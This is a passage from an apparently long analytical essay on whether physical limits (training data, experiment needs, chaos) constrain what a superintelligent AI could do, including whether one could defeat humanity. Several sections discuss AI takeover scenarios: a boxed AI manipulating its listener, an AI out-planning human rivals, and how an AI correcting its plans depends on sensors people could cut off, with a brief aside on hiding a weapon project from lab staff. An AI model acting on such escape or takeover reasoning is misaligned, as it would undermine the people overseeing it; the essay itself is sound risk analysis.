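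*BilliardPhys-Bench* (2026) found a related split in GPT-5.4, an older general-purpose model. The model scored 80.86 per cent on predicting where billiard balls would be after one second, but only 25.76 per cent on identifying the collisions that sent them there. A model can sometimes get the positions roughly right by extending the paths already visible. These tests don't repeat the 2024 experiment, so they don't show whether a large new generator would still fail outside its training range. They suggest, however, that a model can have the right rule in one form and fail to use it in another.

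### Watching and handling

Su and colleagues doubt that more video of any sort will be enough. They trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three small children, and it scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.73 million hours of mostly internet video, scored 52 per cent. They propose adding data about actions and movement, since children may learn physics partly by comparing what they do with what they then see. A child who pushes a cup knows what moved it, unlike someone who only sees the cup move on video. *InternW0* (2026), which presents a world model for robots, likewise argues that such models should learn how interventions change what happens next.

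The evidence for this is fairly thin. When every model scores near chance, the scores don't show which training data is better. The 472 hours also come from three children and add up to about seven weeks of one small child's waking life. Infants pass some tests of object permanence at five months, when they have handled very little. This fits learning by watching, or innate expectations, at least as well as learning by doing.

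*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea directly by training a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on pictures of simulated block towers. In one version of the training, the model proposed how far to move a misplaced block and received a reward based on how stable the resulting tower was. In the other, it learned to copy the best answers. The researchers expected trial and error to produce the more general skill.

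Models trained on one physical task, whether by trial and error or by copying, did poorly on closely related ones. Both versions scored almost exactly 20 out of 20 at centring a block on top of a tower, but slightly below zero when the block lay on the floor beside the tower and had to be moved sideways by a larger distance. A probe could read the block's position from the model's internal numbers even before the training, so the model had the information but didn't use it on the new task. Models trained to judge whether simulated towers were stable got 94 per cent right when trained by trial and error and 97 per cent when trained by copying. On photographs of real wooden towers they got 60 and 59 per cent, where guessing gives 50, and people did better.

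The experiment involved very little interaction. The model made one move per picture and never received an image of the result. In a variant with several steps, it received pictures of the results of two moves that it hadn't chosen. A child playing with blocks, by contrast, makes hundreds of attempts and watches most of them collapse. The experiment is good evidence that rewards on one narrow task don't produce general intuitions about physics, but it barely tests the larger claim that a machine needs long experience of acting.

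### Rules for an unfamiliar game

GPT-6 Astra has since shown that a general-purpose model can work out explicit rules by acting. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when a different harness (the software that gives a model memory and tools) preserved its reasoning from one turn to the next. In a run with the second harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

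Astra used its own shorthand in its notes to record the state of a game, including which parts to lengthen or shorten, by how much and in what order. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, others to handle fights and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what then happened. Training on video also consists of predicting, comparing and correcting, but the corrections go into millions of weights that nobody can easily read, whereas Astra's went into rules that it could apply to positions it had never seen. These results are evidence against the view that AI systems can only imitate remembered cases.

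Success at these games is still some way short of predicting how physical objects behave. ARC Prize itself points out that the games are deterministic and closed-ended and don't represent the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same move in the same situation always has the same result, so one trial can be enough to establish a rule. The game also pauses while the model works out its next move.

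A real cup is harder to predict. Suppose a robot pushes slowly on the side of a cup whose base is w wide. The cup tips over if the push lands higher than w/(2μ) above the table, where μ is again the friction coefficient, and otherwise it slides. With a base of 8 cm and a μ of 0.5, the limit is 8 cm, so a push near the rim of a 10 cm cup knocks it over. If someone has spilled water and μ is 0.2, the limit rises to 20 cm and the same push slides the cup without tipping it. Astra could presumably write down this rule without any trials, but it would still need the value of μ, which a camera can't measure, and a value from before the spill may no longer be right.

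## Learning physical laws, and why experiments are needed

Some writers think a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the general laws of physics from very little evidence. If it could also do without measuring particular facts, such as the friction of one wet table, it would hardly need experiments, and the sceptic's case would be much weaker.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story written to make people take this idea seriously. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a grid of about four million bits. Another grid arrives every ten years. The grids turn out to be frames of a film from a universe with different physics, and by the fifth frame physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

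Yudkowsky concludes that people, Einstein included, make very poor use of their observations. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He allows that it might favour Newton's theory, but says general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

The amount of data makes this sound less absurd. If a camera stores each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour picture as 8 bits, three pictures hold about 3.6 million bits. Yudkowsky's theoretical limit is that one bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty well-chosen bits could therefore pick one hypothesis out of a million. But he also notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity it has no correlation with. For example,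 the pixels in a photograph taken with the lens cap on carry no information about the scene, however many there are.

Considering a hypothesis is different from having evidence for it. For two theories A and B, probability theory gives

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

The first factor on the right is how plausible A was relative to B before the observation, and the second is how much better A predicted the data. An observer can come up with A by thought alone. But if both theories predict the same picture, the second factor is 1 and the odds don't change, however clever the observer is.

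A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal interprets Yudkowsky's claim as being about these odds. The physicist points out that a monkey at a typewriter could produce the right equations by chance, so what matters is whether the frames give anyone a reason to rely on those equations.

Three frames of a falling apple give an observer very little reason to believe that its acceleration is constant. A fall with constant acceleration has three unknowns (the starting height, the starting speed and the acceleration), so three frames are just enough to calculate them, and only a fourth could show that the assumption is wrong. The calculation is also rough. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and locates the apple to within 1 millimetre. The apple falls about 11 millimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second, and the error in that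 difference is about 2.4 millimetres. The observer also doesn't know how long a millimetre or a thirtieth of a second is.

Many laws would fit a film of a falling apple. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, titotal suggests, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation looks extravagant by comparison, because it needs an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. The film also could not show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance rather than, for example, the cube. Over a fall of 1 metre, an inverse-square pull grows by about 0.3 parts in a million and an inverse-cube pull by about 0.5.

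A film of two falling apples would, if anything, count against Newton's law of gravitation, because the apples show no sign of attracting each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In a vacuum, that would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is a tenth of this, because of a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, but it took a deliberate experiment with a ball of about 160 kilograms, a balance that responded to minute twists and a housing to keep out draughts.

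General relativity is even further out of reach. At the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton's theory are of order GM/(rc²), where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light:

(6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 5.97 × 10²⁴) / (6.37 × 10⁶ × (3.00 × 10⁸)²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

Over a fall of 1 metre, that comes to less than a billionth of a metre. If position is measured from video to one part in a thousand, the error is a millimetre, about 1.4 million times as large. Averaging n independent measurements reduces random error in proportion to 1/√n, so it would take about 2 × 10¹² measurements to reduce the error to the size of the effect. At 30 frames a second, that is more than 2,000 years of video of falling apples. Averaging wouldn't remove the errors from air resistance and lens distortion, because they shift every measurement in the same direction.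 Even a perfect camera might not show which theory is right, since Newton's theory with a very slightly stronger pull would fit the fall almost as well.

The evidence that persuaded physicists of general relativity came from astronomy, and a film of a falling apple contains none of it. Mercury's orbit turns by roughly a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers confirmed with photographs of an eclipse.

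One of titotal's alternatives, the accelerating spaceship, gives Yudkowsky's claim a little support. Einstein's path to general relativity began with the thought that someone in a closed room cannot tell gravity from the room's own acceleration, so a reasoner that considered the spaceship would already be near Einstein's starting point. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore defensible as he worded it, but it doesn't support the stronger idea that a superintelligence could learn which laws are true from a few seconds of video.

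An AI may not need to work out physical laws for itself. As titotal concedes, a real AI would have far more information than one that has seen only a few frames. A general-purpose model's training data include physics textbooks that report Cavendish's result and the eclipse measurements. The humans in Yudkowsky's story also rely on experiments that others have done. They escape their confinement partly by reading a handful of the aliens' physics papers, from which they learn more than the aliens had, and then persuade an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials for them.

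### Predicting orbits without finding the law

A system can have plenty of data and still not learn the law that explains them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on planetary motion. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very well. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², that also applies to falling apples.

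The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999), even for solar systems outside its training data.

They then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet, and supplied the correct force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our own solar system. The network predicted the forces poorly, although it should have needed little more training than that if it already represented orbits in Newton's terms. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's output. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was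 Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have learned it from positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two force values from each solar system in the larger test, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. As a check, they gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the formula search then recovered Newton's law from all five samples. This shows that the task was possible, though the simple method was spared some of the hardest work.

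As with the video generators, accurate prediction is poor evidence that a system has found the underlying law. A system that only extends elliptical orbits has no basis for predicting where a planet would go if a passing star pulled on it, whereas Newton's law of gravity covers that case without any new data.

Such networks may still be able to find the law. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the earlier team had encoded positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network began training with an unrelated random list of numbers for each bin, so it started with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu's team used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to handle its own small errors. Given 100 earlier positions, the network did roughly what Kepler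 had done and described the orbit as an ellipse. A probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal numbers almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9).

When the researchers let the network use only the last two positions, they could read the force almost exactly (0.999). Two positions are enough in Newton's theory, because over a short time step Δt

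next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and two points are too few to fit an ellipse. But the researchers chose this restriction because they already knew Newton's law, and they knew to look for force among the network's numbers. Someone studying an unexplained phenomenon would have neither advantage. The version that fitted ellipses also predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler over Newton.

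General-purpose models can state Newton's law, but they don't always recognize when to use it. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, without telling the models that those ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. These models are now old, and GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that newer ones are much better at finding hidden rules. However, Astra could experiment in those games, while the models in the orbit test had only the data they were given.

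### General laws and particular facts

Physicists already know the laws of everyday physics, so it hardly matters whether an AI could rediscover them. The equations of quantum mechanics and electromagnetism in principle determine how a cell or an alloy behaves, though solving them exactly for either one would take far too much computation. An AI is more likely to lack particular facts. For example, when a steel beam will crack depends on its impurities and on how quickly it cooled at the mill, which the equations don't specify. If nobody has recorded these details, someone has to cut a piece from the beam and test it.

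Dangerous plans differ in how many unrecorded facts they need. A plan that uses a well-documented explosive needs no new science, though someone must still carry out the method in a lab, and researchers have tested separately how much AI helps novices do that. If a plan relies on a new material or organism, it needs facts that nobody has yet, and an AI system would depend on experiments to learn them unless it could work them out by reasoning.

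### What limits a very capable researcher

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses the economic idea of marginal returns to consider how much extra intelligence would speed up research. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from more thinking, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

He lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent system. The first is the speed of the outside world. Processes in cells and animals can't be rushed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is missing data. He says particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. The third is that some systems are chaotic, or so complex that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than today's computers. The fourth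 is human constraints, including laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. The fifth is physical laws, such as the speed of light.

The human constraints would work differently for a hostile system. Amodei has in mind an AI that wants to obey the law and avoid hurting anyone. A hostile one could skip the clinical trials, but people might notice and try to stop it. The other four limits would apply to it in full.

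Even so, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because researchers have to repeat experiments some "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't work out by logic. Over longer periods, he expects AI to find ways around many of the limits, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals.

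Critics object that nobody knows how many experiments are unavoidable, and that a far better reasoner might need far fewer than people. One of Amodei's own examples supports them. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. A better reasoner might have realized this much sooner from already published work.

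Better design can also get more out of each experiment. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 ingredients spoils a mixture. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. An experimenter can instead number the ingredients in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures. The first contains every ingredient whose first digit is 1, the second every ingredient whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each mixture that spoils shows that the bad ingredient has a 1 in that position, and each that doesn't shows a 0, so the ten results together identify it. All ten tests can run at the same time, so the whole search takes only as long as one test.

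Intelligence reduces the work about fiftyfold here, but no further. Nine tests with yes-or-no results have only 512 possible outcomes, too few to tell 1,000 ingredients apart. This follows from the limit on bits that Yudkowsky describes. Real problems usually need more tests. If two ingredients spoil the mixture only in combination, there are 499,500 possible pairs and the minimum rises to 19 tests. Results also vary by chance, so experimenters have to repeat them. The objection therefore shows that the number of experiments people need today isn't a fixed requirement, but not that it could fall to zero. Even a single experiment takes as long as the cells take to grow.

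### What an AI-run laboratory needed

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, have tried this in a real laboratory. They connected GPT-5, a general-purpose model well behind today's best, to laboratory robots and had it search for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins from DNA and the contents of broken-up cells, without keeping any cells alive. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that GPT-5 chose the recipes and software rejected any that the robots could not carry out. The robots mixed the rest in plastic plates with 384 wells, left them to react for about 20 hours and measured the protein. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes.

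The work took six rounds and six months. People made changes throughout:

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What people changed during or just after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Diluted or replaced liquids that the robots dispensed unreliably |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Began buying extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Switched to a new DNA design and prepared the cell extract better |
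| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software and the paper with the previous record |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Changed how they scored the proposed recipes |

These counts add up to about 28,000 recipes, although Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000, on 580 plates instead of 480. By any count, the system ran tens of thousands of tests to improve one recipe.

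The best recipe made a gram of protein for $422, against $698 for the previous record, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to GPT-5's reasoning. Results jumped in the fourth round, just after GPT-5 received the record-holders' paper and new software. But the new DNA and the better cell extract arrived at the same time, and they would probably have raised the yield of many recipes. Still, GPT-5 wasn't guessing blindly. Twenty ingredients at five concentrations each would allow about 10¹⁴ recipes, so even 36,000 random tries would cover almost none of them. GPT-5 had also suggested several of the ingredients on which the previous record depended before it received the paper.

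The system had to learn some things that no one could have deduced. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in a 2-millilitre tube but only 0.29 in one of the small wells, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture there. In the first round, copies of the same recipe on one plate often differed by more than 40 per cent, partly because some liquids were hard to dispense accurately. In its notes, GPT-5 pointed out the variation, and Ginkgo's staff tested the liquids by hand and fixed the problem.

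Laboratory staff prepared the liquids, loaded and unloaded the robots, and manually ran the tube tests that set the record. R&D World's report that the system ran with "minimal human intervention" is therefore fair for the design and analysis, but less so for the lab work. OpenAI acknowledges that the lab work still needed experienced operators, and that the result covers only one protein and one production system.

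The reactions account for little of the six months. Six rounds of 20 hours take five days if a laboratory has enough robots to run all of a round's plates at once. The rest of the time went on queues for the machines, faulty liquids, orders for new ingredients and similar delays, which more equipment or a better model could shorten. Research that relies on animal experiments, which can take months each, could be sped up much less. Someone using such a laboratory to develop a weapon would also need its suppliers and staff to keep helping without finding out what the work was for.

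## How chaos limits prediction

Even an AI system that knew the right physical laws and had excellent measurements could not predict some things for long. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so two starting points that no instrument can tell apart soon lead to different results. Some writers argue from this that no AI could ever plan far enough ahead to defeat humanity.

### How long a prediction lasts

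Suppose the first measurement of a chaotic system is wrong by a small amount δ₀. After a time t, the error has grown to about

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The prediction stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance a, the largest error its user can accept. Setting δ(t) equal to a and solving for t gives the prediction time:

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(a/δ₀)

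In a chaotic system, prediction time grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so better measurements gain very little time. If errors double every day, a measurement 1,000 times as accurate makes the prediction last about ten days longer, and gaining another ten days requires a further 1,000-fold improvement. Without chaos, as with a spacecraft coasting through empty space, the error in predicted position grows only in proportion to time, so measuring the spacecraft's speed 1,000 times as accurately makes the prediction last about 1,000 times as long.

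Jeffrey Heninger applied this to a simplified game of pinball in a calculation for AI Impacts. Three discs with a radius R of 2 cm stand in a triangle, separated by gaps L of 5 cm, and a ball bounces between them without friction. If the ball's path shifts sideways by a tiny distance d, the ball hits a disc at a slightly different point, where the angle of the edge differs by at least d/R. The bounce doubles that difference, so the old and new paths leave the disc in directions that differ by at least 2d/R. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d.

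Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows after 12 bounces to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of a disc may miss it completely. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about 8.6 bounces (ln(1,000,000)/ln 5).

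Heninger's limit on the precision of any technology, the width of an atom, is too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. Heninger bases the limit on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle (the more exactly something's position is fixed, the less exact its velocity can be), but for an 80-gram ball, the principle alone would allow a precision of very roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Even with that precision, the prediction would last only about 22 bounces instead of 12, and the jiggling of warm atoms in the discs would probably end it sooner.

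### Forecasting the weather

Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting the weather on a particular day at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to work in 1966 by Jule Charney and others, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later estimates are a little higher. One team calculated that cutting the errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Experiments with nearly identical simulated atmospheres put the limit at 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

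The atmosphere is probably harder to predict than the pinball, because small disturbances in the air grow faster than large ones. In pinball, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the prediction by the same number of bounces, but in the atmosphere each improvement adds less time than the one before. If the first added three days and the next a day and a half, with each later gain half the one before, the total gain would never reach six days, however good the instruments became. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect, though many people use the name for chaos in general.

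Machine-learning models have changed weather forecasting in the past few years. A typical one trains on about 40 years of past weather. It takes the state of the whole atmosphere, predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, and uses that prediction as its next starting point. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models have beaten the best physics simulations at forecasts of up to 10 days, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast.

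These are better forecasts within the accepted limit, but they don't extend it. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose forecasts stayed useful for 9.1 days, meaning that the predicted departures from the seasonal average had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones. They also note that machine-learning models often fail to forecast extremes more severe than any in their training data.

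Part of the models' accuracy seems to come from ignoring detail. Pangu-Weather, a widely used forecaster, has versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each version on its own, the 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0. Small errors grew quickly in the 1-hour version, much as they do in a physics simulation. But that version also runs 24 times for each day of forecast, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up. This comparison can't separate the two causes.

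A toy system gave cleaner evidence, because the researchers could change which variables a model was given without changing its time step. The system had 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. A model trained on only the slow variables, in long steps, predicted them about seven times better than one trained on everything in short steps, and its errors grew about an eighth as fast. It had apparently learned the average effect of the fast variables without tracking them. So even in a chaotic system, a better choice of what to predict can improve a forecast without better measurements.

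However, these models are poorly suited to finding where the limit lies. Chen and colleagues tested four newer ones, each producing many possible forecasts from one starting point. The differences between forecasts spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the researchers concluded that the models have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of the smallest differences. The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak, because all the forecasts began on one day in June 2021 and, at a scale of about 400 km, three of the four models started with differences already too large to grow further. Only NeuralGCM clearly failed to show the growth.

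Vonich and Hakim made their forecasts with hindsight, although the title of their paper suggests that the two-week limit has been broken. They took a known starting state from 2020, ran a model called GraphCast forward, and compared the result with the weather that followed. They then adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the difference, and repeated this many times. Across 732 starting times, these adjustments cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent. In a smaller set that they optimized over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

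Vonich and Hakim argue that the real atmosphere must therefore be predictable at large scales for at least that long. The argument has some force, because an adjusted starting state contains only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the month of weather it reproduced, too few for the search to have simply copied in the answer. But when they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, against 62 per cent in GraphCast, so some of the adjustment must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. The longest forecasts also needed starting numbers with more digits, as the formula for prediction time implies. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a way to find such a starting state before the weather happens.

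### From chaos to safety

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) dismisses as ridiculous a kind of story that circulates among people who worry about AI. In its opening example, an AI confined to a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events too complicated for people to follow, which ends in tiny factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts objects that the AI's plan would at some point depend on a chaotic system. That seems right, but as AI Impacts also says, few people's worries rest on a plan like this.

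The broader argument is that many skills depend on prediction, so where chaos limits prediction, it also limits skill. People may already be close to that limit in some fields, which would leave a more intelligent system little room to do better. AI Impacts compares three games. In noughts and crosses, people already play perfectly. In chess, people were far from the limit, and machines now play much better than they do. In pinball, no player can plan a shot through more than a few bounces.

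AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to manipulation. If an AI simulated someone's brain to test thousands of messages until one worked, the copy would soon stop behaving like the original, because parts of the brain behave chaotically and small differences there typically grow in less than a second. AI Impacts accepts that a lot of human behaviour is still predictable. Advertisers and confidence tricksters influence people without simulating their brains, so the argument counts against precise remote control of a person but not against ordinary persuasion.

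In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that chaos limits how much an AI could gain from long-term planning. They grant that AI may surpass people in engineering, hacking and much of science, and that someone may build an AI with long-term goals. But they say such an AI would be competing with people who have powerful AI tools of their own for shorter tasks. To win, it would need a large advantage in long-term planning. They doubt it would have one, because the further ahead anyone tries to predict, the closer the best possible forecast comes to a simple rule of thumb, and the less extra intelligence helps.

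Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. A chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that can be explained only with an enormous tree of possible moves. An AI chief executive with an equally intricate strategy would rely on predictions that the real world is too chaotic to support. They therefore expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

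Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from the cognitive tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists about 1.0, while mayors scored 0.6 and the chief executives of large companies 0.85. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about 3 standard deviations above average.

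AI Impacts finds some merit in this argument but thinks the conclusion is unlikely. Good rules of thumb for a chaotic system are hard to work out, so intelligence still has some value. Companies may also choose chief executives partly for charisma, which would lower the executives' average test score even if intelligence helped them a great deal. In Barak and Edelman's own table, chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 in companies with 250 or more, so ability seems to matter somewhat even in jobs with long horizons. The data also can't show how useful an ability far outside the human range would be.

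### Control instead of prediction

Critics of the argument from chaos reply that it would also rule out much of what people have already done. People live among the same chaotic systems, yet they have crossed oceans and built cities in places with unpredictable weather. Concluding that a superintelligent AI could do little more would require showing that people have already found most of the useful regularities. Nobody has shown this, or how many remain to be found.

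The critics' other main point is that control can replace prediction. AI Impacts describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, which keeps it away from the part of the table where its path is chaotic. Heninger takes this as evidence of a limit on what intelligence can do, while his critics point out that good players can keep scoring until they are exhausted. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone worried about danger should care more about the score than about whether the player could have predicted every bounce. The critics add that anyone who cared only about the score could open the machine or move the ball with a magnet.

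Suppose a magnet nudges the ball after every bounce, guided by a camera accurate to 0.1 mm. Uncorrected, an error of that size would grow to the radius of a disc in a little over three bounces. But a single head-on bounce increases it to only about 0.5 mm, and the magnet brings it back to 0.1 mm before the next one. The ball could stay between the discs indefinitely, even though the camera is a million times less accurate than the measurement that allowed only 12 predictable bounces.

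A pole balanced on someone's palm can be controlled in the same way. The pole isn't chaotic, since it simply falls over, but small errors grow exponentially here too. If the pole has length l and all its weight at the top, gravity makes a small lean θ accelerate at (g/l)θ, where g is 9.8 m/s². The solution grows in proportion to e^(t/τ), with

τ = √(l/g)

For a pole 1 metre long, τ is about 0.32 seconds, so the lean nearly triples every third of a second. Making the starting lean 100 times smaller would keep the pole standing for only about 1.5 seconds longer.

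Frequent corrections keep the pole up much better than a careful start. If a controller corrects the pole 50 times a second, the lean grows by about 6 per cent between corrections, and the controller can keep the pole up by removing only half of the lean each time. If it corrects once a second, the lean grows 23-fold between corrections. Even removing 90 per cent of the lean each time then leaves it more than twice as large as after the previous correction, and the pole soon falls. Unless corrections are extremely accurate, they have to come more often than about every 0.3 seconds. A large model that took a second to respond would drop the pole, whereas a simple electronic controller with no intelligence could hold it up.

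Some critics go further and argue that chaos helps a controller, since a tiny push at the right moment could in principle redirect a storm. But chaos also makes it harder to predict which push will have the desired effect. The controller can only plan as far ahead as it can predict, then measure and push again. AI Impacts says that cloud seeding, in which aircraft scatter particles to encourage rain, can influence the weather somewhat, but that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their inputs daily.

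### What experts do when they can't predict

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) applies a similar idea to planning. Sotala agrees that no AI could make a single plan that allowed for every possibility, but studies suggest that human experts seldom work from such plans. A fire commander recognizes a familiar kind of fire and knows what usually works. If the fire looks unfamiliar, the commander imagines how a few actions would turn out. A chess master can't calculate a win from the first move but still beats a novice by responding better to each position.

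People acquire this kind of expertise only in some fields. According to research that Sotala reviews, weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters become good at their jobs, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts mostly do not. Experts need regularities to learn from and quick, clear feedback on their mistakes. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, experts predicted distant events no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

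Tetlock's later results were more hopeful. The best amateur forecasters in a large tournament predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.25 in the first year, against 0.37 for the others. If people differ that much, the average person evidently doesn't forecast as well as is possible, and an AI that could keep track of more causes at once might do better than even the best forecasters. But the tournament's questions had clear answers, mostly known within months, so the result is little guide to how well anyone can forecast the next decade.

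Even a small edge can be valuable under uncertainty. Sotala cites poker and warfare as fields where nobody can be sure of the outcome but better decisions reliably improve the odds. A player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round has about an 82 per cent chance of winning most of 100 independent rounds, and a better than 99 per cent chance of winning most of 1,000. Barak and Edelman could agree but reply that people with good AI tools would have much the same edge. An attempt to seize power may also offer only one round, so a small edge would have no chance to accumulate.

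Sotala concludes from this evidence that the limits of prediction don't much limit what AI could do, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. An AI could learn a good deal from records of past wars and coups, much as chess players learn from published games, but it couldn't practise defeating humanity and study its mistakes. By the survey's own account of expertise, this lack of practice should make a first attempt unreliable, and chaos adds to the difficulty.

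### Which dangerous plans depend on long predictions

Some things will probably remain unpredictable for any intelligence, including the weather on a particular day several months ahead, the exact path of a freely bouncing ball, and many details of what someone will think and do tomorrow. Long-term history may be unpredictable as well. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who imagine a twentieth century in which Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each been conceived as a girl. Events would almost certainly have taken another course, but nobody can work out which one.

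Most routes to physical harm don't require predictions like these. A robot arm can measure again after a fraction of a second. An attacker who needs calm weather can wait for a good next-day forecast. Other plans depend only on averages, which are often predictable even when individual events aren't. For example, an arsonist can expect a fire to spread through a dry forest without knowing which tree will catch fire first.

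Chaos would hinder a plan that has to run for a long time without correction, such as the one that begins with a changed tone of voice. It would also hinder a plan that depends on exactly how one person reacts, if the AI has no second option. A capable planner would avoid such plans, just as professional pinball players avoid the middle of the table, where the ball's path is hard to predict.

An AI that instead corrects its plan as it goes needs continuing access to information about what is happening and to whatever it controls. Each new action gives people another chance to notice what it is doing and adjust their own plans. If they cut off its sensors or communications, its errors start to grow again, and how long its plan keeps working depends on how fast they grow.

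## What physics and mathematics allow a computer to do

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict. Other physical laws limit how fast and how efficiently a machine can think, and some mathematical problems take more steps than any computer could finish. The sceptical argument depends on how low these limits are.

### The heat from erasing a bit

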